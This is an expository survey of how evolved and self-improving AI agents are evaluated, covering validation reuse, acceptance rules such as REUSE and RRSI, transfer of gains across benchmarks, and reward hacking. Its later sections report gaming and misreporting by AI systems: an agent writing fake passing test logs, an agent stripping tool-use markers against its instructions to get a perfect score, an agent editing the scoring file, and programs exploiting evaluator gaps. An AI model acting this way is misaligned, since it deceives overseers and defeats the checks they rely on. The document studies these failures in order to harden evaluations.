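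One exception is the Higgs boson contest, where the team in first place on the public leaderboard fell to eighth in the final ranking. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. This is closer to evolutionary search than to normal competition practice.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest that reuse is often harmless because successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. Suppose a search reads thousands of scores, but someone who never saw the validation data can rebuild its result from a short message. The result is then one of the limited number that such messages can describe, so the union bound applies to all of them at once. With probability $1-\delta$, the error is at most

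$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of possible messages and $n$ the number of validation examples.

One experiment tested this with agents based on Claude Opus. An explorer agent improved a machine-learning model using validation scores, for up to several hundred rounds. A second agent compressed the explorer's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent had to rebuild the model from the prompt and the training data, without the explorer's code or the validation data. Across eight datasets, the explorers reached 41 new best scores. With 32-token prompts, the rebuilt models came within 5% of the explorer's result or beat it in 38 of these cases. With an empty prompt, they only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the short prompts did convey the improvements. One language-model strategy with about 30 non-default choices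 still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but did clearly worse at 8.

In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. On all eight datasets, it did as well as it did with full scores, or slightly better.

Rebuilding from short prompts can also expose overfitting. When Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data in 38 of 102 cases. Rebuilding from 128-token prompts failed in all 38 of those cases, and in only 6 of the other 64.

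This is good evidence that the explorers' strategies were simple, but weaker evidence that reuse is safe for evolved agents. The seven datasets other than the language-modelling one had validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples, so even the luckiest of several hundred scores could be only a little too high. The bound is less informative than the experiments. For a 32-token message, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, it allows an error of 20 points, although Bertran and colleagues point out that real prompts use far fewer token combinations. With one-bit feedback, 50 submissions and seven improvements, the corresponding bound is 4.7 points at 5,000 examples but 43 points at 60 examples. Harnesses may also be harder to compress than training recipes, since they can contain many separate rules for particular kinds of task.

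Automated tuning also has a worse record on overfitting than Kaggle's participants. Bertran and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues (2025), which found that hyperparameter search often overfit, usually mildly but sometimes badly enough to choose settings worse than the defaults. Still, the compression result fits AIRA2's finding that noisy evaluation, rather than memorised data, explained the decline in earlier agents.

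### A rule for accepting changes

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) turns these ideas into REUSE, an acceptance rule for self-improving systems. In each round the proposer submits $K$ candidates, and REUSE runs them on the same fixed set of tasks as the current system. For each candidate, it ignores tasks that both systems pass or both fail. If $M$ tasks remain and the candidate passes $n_+$ of them, the p-value is the chance of at least $n_+$ heads in $M$ fair coin flips. The proposer receives the identity of the accepted candidate, if any, but no scores. It can use separate development data without restriction.

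The p-value has to fall below a limit that shrinks as the search goes on. In round $t$, after $p$ accepted changes, each comparison may use an error probability of

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the total risk of error that the user accepts. The binomial coefficient counts the rounds in which the $p$ changes could have occurred, and $K^p$ counts which candidates they could have been. The last factor of $K$ covers the candidates in the current round. The limits for all possible histories add up to at most $\alpha$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, therefore, every accepted change in the whole search is a real improvement on the population of tasks. Part of each $\delta$ goes to the coin-flip test, and the rest to a lower bound on the size of the improvement.

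On a small benchmark this rule is nearly impossible to satisfy. In the 60-task search with one candidate per round, $\alpha$ = 0.05, and half of $\delta$ for the coin-flip test, a candidate that loses no tasks has to win at least 8 in the first round. In round 40, after three accepted changes, it would have to win 34. If the current system already solves 36 tasks, a candidate can win at most 24, so REUSE would reject even one that solves all 60.

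Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a much larger evaluation set. The candidates were versions of a conventional machine-learning program that predicts forest type from map data, rather than agents, and a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, made the revisions. They ran 30 searches with each method, each lasting 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round. They counted an accepted change as false if it didn't improve accuracy on another 50,000 examples.

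| Acceptance rule | Gain, 2,000 examples | False changes in 30 runs | Gain, 10,000 examples | False changes in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 7.04 points | 75 | 7.19 points | 71 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| 5% split evenly over all tests | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

With 2,000 examples, about 19% of the changes that the simplest rule accepted did not really help. They probably did little harm, because the rule's final programs were as good as those from REUSE. The rule's estimate of its total gain was also only 0.43 points too high. REUSE therefore provides evidence that each change helped, but it does not produce a better final program.

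REUSE's large lead over the evenly split test at 2,000 examples is harder to explain. With eight candidates per round and a total risk of 5% for both tests, REUSE requires stronger evidence than the even split once it has accepted a change, and by the tenth round even if it hasn't. Counting possible histories makes a test stricter, so it can't explain the extra progress. REUSE may have benefited from its lenient early rounds, or from the way candidates were chosen for testing.

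### Tasks, runs and retests

The number of tasks limits how small an improvement a search can detect. In the 60-task example, two equal candidates get different results on 20% of tasks on average. At that rate, a single planned comparison needs about 500 tasks to detect a true gain of 5 points with 80% probability, using a one-sided 5% test. If the 5% false-positive risk is split across 40 candidates fixed in advance, each comparison needs about 1,200 tasks. With 60 tasks, a single comparison can reliably detect only gains of about 14 points or more.

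When more tasks are available, it is better to run new tasks than to repeat old ones. With 240 runs, testing on 60 tasks four times each gives a standard error of 5.2 points for performance on new tasks, while testing on 240 different tasks once each gives 3.2. Repeats make sense when tasks are scarce, but giving every candidate the same number is wasteful. Reducing the expected excess in the best score of 40 candidates to 2 points would take about 20 runs per candidate on each of the 60 tasks, or 48,000 in all. Running every candidate once per task and then giving the top five 20 new runs per task takes 8,400.

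The first scores of those five shouldn't count in the final comparison. Averaging the winner's lucky 69% with a fresh 60% would leave half of the excess.

Waiting until the end to retest is also risky, because a leader with a lucky score can keep out better candidates. If a leader with a true score of 60% happens to score 69%, a candidate with a true score of 65% would fail to beat it about four times in five. Retesting a candidate before it replaces the leader is safer. The Ladder's margin of one standard error limits the number of retests, since only about one in six equally good candidates would pass it by chance. RRSI uses a noise band for a similar purpose.

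Retesting agents on the search tasks corrects for lucky runs, but not for tasks that happen to suit a particular agent. Correcting for that requires a selection set of new tasks. Choosing among five finalists on 240 new tasks can still overstate the winner's score by up to about 4 points, so the reported score has to come from a separate test set.

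## Whether gains carry over to other tasks

A higher score on the search set is useful only if the agent also does better on tasks that did not guide the search. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Wang and colleagues found that an evolved harness did no better than the original on new tasks, and they argue that reported gains come largely from repeated attempts at the same tasks. In the AIRA2 experiments, by contrast, test results kept improving once the evaluation was sound. According to Xia and colleagues, ordinary searches lose most of their gains on other benchmarks, but a search with suitable limits keeps them.

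AIRA2's test examples come from the same competition as its search examples, while Xia and colleagues also use other benchmarks with different tasks, tools and graders. A gain that holds on new examples from one dataset may not hold on another benchmark.

### Contest programs on private tests

The smallest change to a task is to keep the problem and replace the test cases. Pelleriti and colleagues did this with EvoTrace, their collection of records from 121 searches by four frameworks. Each search ran for 100 rounds on one of 16 tasks, ten of them from the programming-contest site AtCoder. On the private tests, two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, and OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve had opposite results on one problem.

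The comparison covers only 30 search-problem pairs, seven or eight per framework, so 30% may mean two or three problems. This sample is enough to show that a rising public score can be misleading, but too small to rank the frameworks. Two frameworks also got opposite results on one problem with the same public tests, which suggests that weak public tests aren't the whole explanation.

### Extra attempts at the same tasks

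A harness search runs the agent on every task many times. The agent will solve some tasks on the third or fourth attempt even if the harness never changes, so a fair test has to give the original harness the same number of attempts. Wang and colleagues made this comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They allowed five attempts per task and averaged the results over three models. They used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) for the search, which revises prompts, tools and memory based on an analysis of earlier runs. The starting harness had a single command-line tool.

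| Method | No tests available, % solved | Tests available, % solved in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness evolved on all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness revised separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

A single attempt with the starting harness solved about 68% of tasks. Even without tests, the model beat the evolved harness by 5 points when it chose the best of its own five independent attempts. With tests, five attempts with successive versions of the evolved harness solved fewer tasks than five attempts with the starting harness.

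A matched budget slightly disadvantages harness evolution, because the search runs once and the resulting harness can be used on any number of new tasks, while extra attempts must be repeated for every task. Reuse helps only if the improvement transfers, so Wang and colleagues also split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the final harness and 34 for the test. The average on the test tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

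They interpret this as severe overfitting, but the search had gained little even on the tasks that guided it, where the evolved harness raised the success rate of a single attempt only from 67.6% to 69.7%. The test is also small, with two runs on each of 34 tasks, so a change of 1.4 points is a difference of one run. If the runs vary as much as in the 60-task example of the last section, the average change over three models has a standard error of about 3 points, so the test could easily miss a real gain of 5 points. The result is good evidence that five rounds of this search achieve little on Terminal-Bench, but weak evidence that larger gains would not carry over to other tasks.

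EvoTrace also supports the objection about computation. Pelleriti and colleagues took intermediate programs from searches on mathematical problems and tuned only their numerical constants with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for choosing settings from few trials. With 24 evaluations each, 13 of the 15 programs matched or beat the final result of the search they came from. The searches had found the structure of these programs, but tuning the constants, which takes little computation, could have replaced most of what the searches did afterwards.

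Harness changes did beat extra attempts in unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out by playing. On its 25 public games, with 2,000 actions per game, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could rewrite the harness during play. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote their own tools, such as one for comparing two frames of a game. This answers the objection about computation, since both versions had the same budget. It isn't evidence of transfer, though, because the agent adapted the harness to each game separately.

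### How RRSI limits a search

Xia and colleagues ran longer searches, of 20 to 40 rounds, and designed RRSI (*regularized recursive self-improvement*) to make the gains last. In machine learning, regularisation restricts a model so that it learns the general pattern in its data rather than chance details. RRSI allows changes to any part of the harness, but it limits how many can be added at once and which ones are kept.

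Each round starts with an analysis of the current harness's failures on the search set. The proposer then writes two candidates, and the number of separate edits in each can't exceed

$$b_t = b_{\min} + (b_{\max} - b_{\min})\cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\Big)$$

rounded to a whole number, where $t$ is the current round and $T$ the total. In the coding search, the limit falls from four edits to one over 20 rounds. A candidate with many edits can owe its higher score to one useful change and bring along several that merely suit the search tasks. When there is only one edit, any real change in the score is due to it.

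The proposer also receives a log of earlier edits, which lists how each one affected score and cost and whether the search kept it. If the score hasn't risen by more than noise for three rounds, RRSI reserves one of the two candidates for a part of the harness that no evaluated edit has touched.

A critic reads the code changes before any evaluation. It is the same language model as the proposer, Claude Opus 4.8. It rejects code that contains names, values, answers or rules specific to the search tasks, so such code never gets a high score that could lead later rounds to build on it. In the coding search, it rejected only one of 38 candidates outright, because that candidate changed a different component from the one the proposer had declared. The critic therefore removed no task-specific code in that search, though it may have removed some in the others.

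RRSI runs the surviving candidates on the whole search set. Each must score at least $S^* - \delta$, where $S^*$ is the best score so far and $\delta$ is a *noise band*, set by running the unchanged starting harness repeatedly and measuring how far its scores differ. The band is 1.7 percentage points for coding and 0.4 for legal work. If the rule used the current harness's score instead of the best score, a series of declines, each small enough to pass as noise, could add up.

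A candidate whose gain exceeds the noise band must also satisfy a cost rule:

$$\Delta C \le \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta S$$

Here $\Delta C$ is the relative increase in tokens per run and $\Delta S$ is the gain in score. For coding, the rule allows 10% more tokens, plus another 25% for each additional success in 178 runs. One candidate had seven more successes, so its limit was 185% more tokens. It used 130% more, so it passed.

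A gain within the noise band does not justify using more tokens. To be accepted, a candidate with such a gain mainly has to save tokens or add a kind of component that no accepted edit has used, such as a memory. In the first coding round, two candidates told the agent to verify its work before finishing. One gained 3.93 points and was added to the harness. The other gained 1.69 points, just inside the band, and used 26.1% more tokens, so RRSI rejected it.

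The last limit is pruning. If edits to a component have brought no gain for several rounds, RRSI lists it for deletion and the proposer tries to remove it.

### Results on other benchmarks

In the most detailed test, Xia and colleagues ran the search on 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, and held out 40 others. They then ran the final harness unchanged on JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents, three benchmarks of other professional work. They also ran four existing search methods with the same starting harness, model, search tasks and number of candidates. Separately, they tested RRSI with groups of its limits removed.

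| Harness | Search set | New legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| Unregularised search | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI without limits on proposals | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 |
| RRSI without limits on acceptance | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 |
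| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

The unregularised search gained 3.4 points on the search set but only 0.6 on the other benchmarks. RRSI gained 1.1 points on the search set and 3.9 on the other benchmarks. The starting harness already scored 89.4 on the search set, so RRSI had far more room to improve on the others. RRSI closed about 10% of the gap to 100 on the search set and 6% on the other benchmarks, while the unregularised search closed 32% and 1%.

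The middle column, which bears directly on the dispute, shows that every search improved results on new legal tasks by 1.6 to 2.3 points. The unregularised search kept 2.0 points of its 3.4-point gain. Most of the loss came with the move to another benchmark.

Extra computation can't explain RRSI's advantage over the other searches. Its harness used 2.42 million tokens per run on the search set, compared with 3.80 million for the unregularised one. But it used 55% more than the starting harness, and Xia and colleagues accept that some of the gain comes from this. They don't report how the starting harness performs with the same extra tokens, for example through additional attempts.

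The evidence that the gains are real is fairly good. The 95% confidence intervals for RRSI's improvement exclude zero on all three other benchmarks, and a second RRSI search from the same starting point averaged 43.7. The evidence that RRSI outperforms unregularised search is weaker, because Xia and colleagues report only one search for each of the other methods and ablations. Still, all seven scored between 38.0 and 41.9, well below both RRSI searches.

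Because the ablation removes limits in groups, it can't show which of the critic, the noise band and the cost rule matters most. The final harnesses offer some clues. Meta-Harness had accumulated a 730-word work method that opens with a statement that the document will be graded against a strict rubric, and then closely follows the legal benchmark's grading scheme. TTHE had about 8,500 words of instructions, about 1,000 of which apply only to documents with tracked changes. RRSI accepted four edits out of 32 evaluated candidates. One makes the agent recheck the coverage and depth of its work, and the other three read the finished file back and report problems such as a source value that appears nowhere in it.

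The harnesses from the older methods contained no task names, so a critic that checked only for names would have passed them. The legal grading scheme is a plausible reason Meta-Harness's gains did not transfer, but Xia and colleagues did not test this by deleting the grading instructions.

RRSI's coding gains also shrank on a second benchmark. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, a search on Terminal-Bench raised the score by 14.1 points on that benchmark but by only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gains were 6.0 and 1.8. Xia and colleagues also gave the harness evolved with Gemini 3.5 Flash to a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, whose Terminal-Bench score rose from 11.2% to 14.6%. The harness therefore helped another model, but on the same tasks that guided the search.

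### Language-model judges and simulators

Language models grade all four professional benchmarks. A harness could therefore score higher by producing documents with features that these graders reward, even if the documents are no better. That gain would carry over to any benchmark whose graders reward the same features.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe this problem with a simple model. Let $b$ be the amount by which the judge in the search overrates a system, and let $\lambda$ be the extent to which the judge in the final test shares that bias. If the final judge has no other systematic error, the expected difference between the measured gain and the true gain is

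$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[b(\text{final system}) - b(\text{starting system})\big].$$

New tasks don't remove this error if $\lambda$ stays high. In the RRSI experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash grades the legal search tasks and APEX-Agents, and its scores make up half of the JobBench result. GDPval uses a panel of three other models, which compare the agent's document with one written by a human expert. RRSI gained 3.5 points there, about as much as on APEX-Agents, so a bias specific to Gemini 3.5 Flash can't account for the whole improvement. The panel could still share a more general bias, such as scoring longer documents higher.

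The engineering tests rule out this explanation for their own gains, because a simulator or another fixed program, rather than a model, checks each design. Xia and colleagues evolved RRSI's harness on 61 tasks from EngDesign and raised its score from 50.0 to 54.9. On Frontier-Eng, a different engineering benchmark, the same harness's score rose from 17.7 to 22.0, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 12.1 points for the gain. However, the ablation, which tests RRSI without each group of limits, covers only the professional tasks, so its results still depend on model judges.

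### New levels and new games

Benchmarks differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell how far a gain carries over. Games can be varied in smaller steps, because a generator can produce new levels of a chosen difficulty. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this in *SelfImprove-Bench* to test three methods on six games. ACE keeps a growing playbook of advice, AHE edits prompts, tools and code, and HyperAgents uses an improver program to edit the agent's code. Each agent practised on one game and then took tests that were increasingly unlike its practice.

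The researchers report the share of the remaining gap that the practice closed,

$$\frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{reference}} - s_{\text{before}}}$$

so that 100% means the agent reached the reference score. The table counts the 18 combinations of method and game.

| Test after practice | Better | Same | Worse | Median share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New levels, same difficulty | 16 | 0 | 2 | 19% |
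| Harder levels | 14 | 0 | 4 | 17% |
| Another game that needs the same main skill | 9 | 2 | 7 | about 3% |

The gains mostly carry over to harder levels of the same game, but on a different game agents are about as likely to improve as not. All three methods did better at Sweepmine after practising on Hero, but worse at Hero after practising on Sweepmine. HyperAgents improved in five of eight tests on games that need a different main skill.

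Individual results are noisy because two of the games have only five fixed evaluation tasks each. This noise may explain why the agents did worse in 8 of the 18 combinations on levels they had already seen, even though they nearly always improved on new ones.

In Combat, practice on varied levels helped much more than practice on one repeated level. HyperAgents initially scored 0.597 on new Combat levels. Practice on a single level raised this to 0.772, while practice on many random levels of the same difficulty raised it to 1.433. In Hero, practice on a single level gave a slightly better result at the same difficulty (0.100 against 0.085) but a worse one on harder levels.

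Xu and colleagues also used a language model to classify the changes that each method kept. It labelled 36.5% of HyperAgents' changes as useful beyond the game at hand, compared with 14.2% for ACE and 7.8% for AHE. But HyperAgents improved in only two of the six tests on another game with the same main skill, while ACE improved in four and AHE in three. Six tests per method is a small sample, but the results suggest that a change that looks general won't necessarily transfer, which is a reason for caution about critics that screen changes by reading them.

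### What published studies report

Many papers don't contain the comparisons needed to settle the dispute. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, a broader category than evolved agents. They recorded which tests each study reports:

- 60% evaluate the final system on tasks that played no part in any selection.
- 37% compare it with an alternative that had a matched budget.
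- 22% repeat the whole search at least once and evaluate the results independently.

The first figure is probably too high. An AI assistant did most of the coding of the studies. A human independently coded a random sample of 30, and a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 disagreements. Among the self-improvement studies in that sample, only 45% had fully separate evaluation tasks and 14% had independently evaluated repeats.

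Only 26 of the 90 studies give enough information to compare results during the search with results outside it, and 22 of those report that some gain transferred only partly or not at all. Chen and colleagues point out that this isn't a failure rate for the field. Researchers may be more likely to publish both results when the difference is interesting, and in some cases the failure concerns a rival method or a rejected candidate.

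How well gains carry over also varies. In the ECG-RSI system, errors on the data that guided the search fell from 39.63% to 21.33% over three rounds, but the successive gains on outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38. The Mendel Gödel Machine gained 42.4 points on its 60 search tasks, rising from 50.8% to 93.2%. Its gains on two other coding benchmarks were smaller but still substantial, at 10.0 and 13.3 points.

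Some losses outside the search occur because the candidate with the highest score was partly lucky, as the last section's formula predicts. In a study of a system called Athanor, a winning candidate's first score was higher than the average of its later scores in 19 of 23 cases.

Chen and colleagues also examined 26 studies that claim a system became better at improving itself. Only four gave an early and a late version of the improver the same starting system and the same budget. Without that control, a late improver may look better only because it works on an agent that is easier to improve.

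### How much the search learns about its tasks

These findings may be compatible because the searches differ in how much information they get about their data, though none of these papers proposes this explanation. AIRA2 receives one number per program, calculated from labels that its agents can't see. The harness searches use full records of about a hundred tasks, including the task documents and the agent's mistakes. A proposer that sees all this can fit the harness to its tasks much more closely than one that sees only scores.

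Some of the evidence is consistent with the idea that gains carry over better when agents cannot see the tests. In experiments by Bertran, Roth and Wu, agents often overfitted when they could read the validation examples, though their instructions also encouraged overfitting. The Mendel Gödel Machine withholds its tests and their results from the agents, and it kept sizeable gains on other benchmarks.

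But the amount of feedback can't be the main explanation. RRSI and the unregularised search learned from the same kind of records, yet their results on other benchmarks differed by 3.3 points. StarHarness kept large gains on its holdout tasks, although its proposer reads complete runs of the search tasks. Two of the frameworks in EvoTrace overfitted on contest problems despite having limited access to the evaluator.

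The number of tasks also affects how reliable a score is. Suppose a proposer read no records and learned only whether the search accepted each of 32 candidates, the number RRSI evaluated in its legal search. At 95% confidence, the last section's union bound over the $2^{32}$ possible histories allows an error of up to 33 points with 120 tasks and 3.6 points with 10,000. Real errors are usually much smaller, but hiding the records from a search on 120 tasks would not by itself guarantee a reliable score. A dataset with thousands of hidden labels gives much better protection.

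The distance between the search tasks and the test tasks explains more of the disagreement. AIRA2 kept its gains on new examples from the same competitions. The unregularised legal search kept more than half of its gain on new tasks from the same benchmark, despite all the records it could use. Most of the game agents improved on new levels. Gains became small or erratic when the benchmark or the game changed. The flat result on Terminal-Bench doesn't fit this pattern, but that search had gained only about 2 points in the first place.

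An experiment could separate the two explanations by running the same harness search twice on the same tasks, once with full records and once with scores alone. If the amount of feedback is the main cause, the scores-only version should keep more of its gain, both on new tasks of the same kind and on other benchmarks. If distance is the main cause, both versions should do well on the new tasks and lose most of their gains on the other benchmarks.

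## Passing the verifier without doing the task

If a program scores well because the verifier doesn't check for a fault in its output, output with the same fault will usually score well on tasks that the search never used. A gain can therefore carry over to every new task without being an improvement. This is a form of *reward hacking*, raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Unlike a lucky score, the score stays high when someone reruns the winner with the same verifier.

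Reward hacking doesn't require intent. A language model may make a coding mistake that happens to raise the score, and the search then keeps the mistake and builds on it. Older evolutionary searches exploited game engines and weak test suites in the same way. In recent cases, the verifier failed to check a property of the output, the program's behavior outside the search tasks, or the source of the evidence.

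### Policies that kept everything

A language model stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token of its prompt to avoid recomputing them. For long prompts, this KV cache can take as much memory as the model itself. An eviction policy saves memory by choosing which tokens to drop from the cache. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu et al., 2026) evolved such policies with OpenEvolve. Fitness was the model's accuracy on RULER, a benchmark that requires finding and using information in a long text. In most searches, a policy had to discard 83% of the tokens, leaving about 700 of 4,096.

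Each policy gives every token a score and keeps the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. The last step looks like this:

`np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

The selection code rearranges all the token positions so that the best $k$ come last, then takes those $k$ with `[-k:]`. In two of four searches, a revision dropped `[-k:]`, so the function returned every position and the model kept its whole cache. The evaluator measured accuracy but never compared the number of kept tokens with the budget. Both resulting policies scored 95.6, about the same as the model without compression.

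Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters and retested both policies, this time discarding 88% of the tokens. One scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. The stricter setting explains part of the drop, since ChunkKV, a human-designed policy, also fell from 85.1 to 69.2. The first policy was about as good as ChunkKV and the second was far worse, although the first and second had the same false score.

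The repaired evaluator requires exactly $k$ different positions, all within the text. It treats any other output as invalid instead of giving it a low score. Policies that keep whole chunks of 20 neighbouring tokens can't always match the budget exactly, so the paper lists looser conditions for them. They must return at least one position, and all positions must be valid and distinct. A chunk policy that kept the whole text would meet these conditions. Poudel and colleagues also propose rejecting any output that covers the whole text, but a policy could pass that check by dropping a single chunk. Limiting the output to the budget plus one chunk would be safer.

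It would be safer still for the candidate policy to return only the scores and for the evaluator to keep the $k$ highest. This would have made little difference to the result here, because replacing chunk selection with a plain choice of the best tokens changed it by only about 0.1 points.

Many engineering problems have constraints that are just as easy to check. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran evolutionary searches on ten computer systems problems. They point out that it is simple to test whether a load balancer schedules all its tasks or a router forwards every packet. An evaluator that measured only speed could reward a router for dropping packets.

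### What AlphaEvolve users report

Mathematical problems also have precise constraints, but evaluators still fail to check some of them. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. The paper describes reward hacking as a frequent failure, and one participant said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." It doesn't report how many experiments were affected.

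Another person told Bäuerle and colleagues about a program that defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant. Suppose the task is to fit as many spheres as possible around a central one, and the evaluator counts them with Python's `len` function. A program could return a list-like object that holds 500 spheres but has a `len` of 600. This works even though AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, because `len` runs code that the candidate supplied. The evaluator can avoid the problem by converting the output to plain numbers and counting them itself.

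The mathematicians usually found such loopholes by running a short experiment and looking at the result, then corrected the evaluation function and started again. They seldom read the programs, which could be more than 1,000 lines long, and instead checked the mathematical objects that the programs produced, often as pictures. This works when an expert can recognise a wrong answer by sight, but it would help little with a cache policy's output.

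### Search tasks written into the program

A program can also produce correct output on the search tasks by relying on what those tasks have in common. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses for agents that write secure code. In one of their benchmarks, SecRepoBench, an agent fills in a missing part of a real C or C++ program. The result has to pass functional tests and withstand an input that exploits a known flaw. Thirty tasks guide the search, another 30 involve the same families of crashes, and a further 30 involve families absent from the search tasks.

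For comparison, Yu and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on these tasks. It repeatedly produced agents built around the crashes in the search set. One agent assumed that every task involved reading past the end of a block of memory while decoding UTF-8 text. Another had a fixed series of repairs for bugs that wrote past the end of a block. The share of secure solutions rose from 56.7% to 76.7% on the search tasks, but stayed at 66.7% on new tasks with familiar crashes and at 46.7% on new tasks with unfamiliar ones.

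The Darwin Gödel Machine paper found no memorised tests in its own experiments. Its search used ordinary software issues, so a recipe for fixing one kind of bug would have helped little. A set of 30 similar crashes probably rewards such recipes much more.

These agents did repair the search tasks, so their failure could equally be called overfitting. Held-out tasks expose this failure, but they would not have exposed the cache policies, because those would have returned every token on new texts too.

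A variant of the method in *Harmony Harness* is a clearer case of reward hacking. It scored perfectly on the 30 search tasks, with every solution functional and every exploit blocked, while the starting harness achieved both on only 46.7% of tasks. But when the researchers inspected the winning harness's runs, they found that its code was not secure. The agent had not changed the scorer, which was protected throughout.

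Yu and colleagues don't explain how insecure code passed. One likely reason is that each security verdict depends on a single known exploit. For example, code that rejects one malicious file can still crash on a slightly different file that attacks the same flaw. Yu and colleagues say that none of the measured security carried over, but they give no held-out score for this variant.

They blame the use of search-set results to decide which candidates to accept. However, the acceptance rule only required that the functional pass rate not fall, so it did not itself select for security. This variant also let the proposer read the grader's raw error output, which may matter more because the proposer could write harnesses that dealt with those particular failures. Running the variant again without the error output would show which change was responsible. Attacking each flaw with several exploits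 and keeping some of them out of the search would help in either case.

### Evidence that the candidate produces

Coding agents run tests while they work and use the results to decide what to do next. In some runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent never ran the tests, and its language model instead wrote a fake log showing that they had all passed. The log then became part of the model's context, and the model later treated the code as tested.

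The developers tried to evolve agents that made fewer false claims of having used a tool. Their check relied on markers that the agent's code added to its log when it used a tool. One agent removed the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The check could then no longer detect false claims, so the agent got a perfect score.

Both cases were vulnerable because the agent controlled the record. Self-reported accuracy in machine-learning agents has the same weakness. The fix is to have the program that runs the tools write the log, to store that log where the agent can't change it, and to score only that copy.

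Yu and colleagues use two checks of this kind inside the search. Before each revision, a language model diagnoses the parent's failures and must quote evidence from its run records. A program checks that the cited file exists and contains the quotation, which must be at least 24 characters long. If the quotation still fails after one retry, the revision goes ahead without the diagnosis. This stops invented quotations, but the model can still draw a wrong conclusion from a real one.

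The second check protects the tests that each harness includes for its own code. The proposer can edit these tests, and the easiest way to remove a failure is to delete the test. Each new harness must therefore contain every named test assertion from its parent. The check can't detect whether an assertion still tests anything useful.

### Keeping the scorer out of reach

If a candidate can write to the files that calculate its score, no other check is reliable. Yu and colleagues tested this by removing their protections. The agent immediately edited `evaluate.py`, the file with the scoring code, and the search then scored 100% on every measure. They don't say how many times they ran this test, but one case is enough to show that an agent can do this.

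In the normal setup, each evaluation runs in a separate container that has no network access and doesn't include the reference solutions or held-out tasks. The proposer can change anything in the harness, but not the evaluator, task definitions or tests, which the system copies before every edit and restores afterwards.

These measures protect the scorer's code but don't correct its mistakes. The harness with the perfect security score evolved with all of them in place. The cache policies also passed without changing the evaluator, because it had no length check.

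### Limits on edits

Cheng and colleagues recommend preventing reward hacking by restricting which code a search may edit. A common method is to place markers in the program and allow changes only between them. The markers have to be enforced, as Poudel and colleagues discovered in a later search. They had moved the function that selects tokens outside the editable region and assumed OpenEvolve wouldn't change it. But OpenEvolve's default prompt didn't mention the markers, and the code that applied edits didn't check them.

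After 1,073 iterations, the best policy in this search scored 90.70, within about half a point of the best policy in the whole study. By iteration 1,264, a new policy had taken the lead with 95.61, but the language model had rewritten the protected function and dropped `[-k:]` again. The search discarded the earlier policy, so the researchers had to pick it out by hand to report it as their result.

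They propose a change of about ten lines that would make OpenEvolve reject edits outside the markers, and a sentence in the prompt explaining the rule. They haven't reported a search with the complete fix. Even if the fix works, it would have prevented only the later failure, because the selection step was editable in the earlier searches. A length check in the evaluator would have caught both failures.

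Limits on edits also restrict what a search can discover. A search for a cache policy needs only a small editable region, but a search for a harness may have to change prompts, tools and control flow together. For harnesses, it makes more sense to let the search edit everything except the scorer, as Yu and colleagues do.

### Reviewing setups and candidates

A second agent can look for problems that nobody has written a check for. AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critique agent that reviews the experiment's setup for known kinds of loophole before the search begins. Bäuerle and colleagues found it effective against common loopholes, but reward hacks still often appeared during the search, and a review done beforehand can't find new ones.

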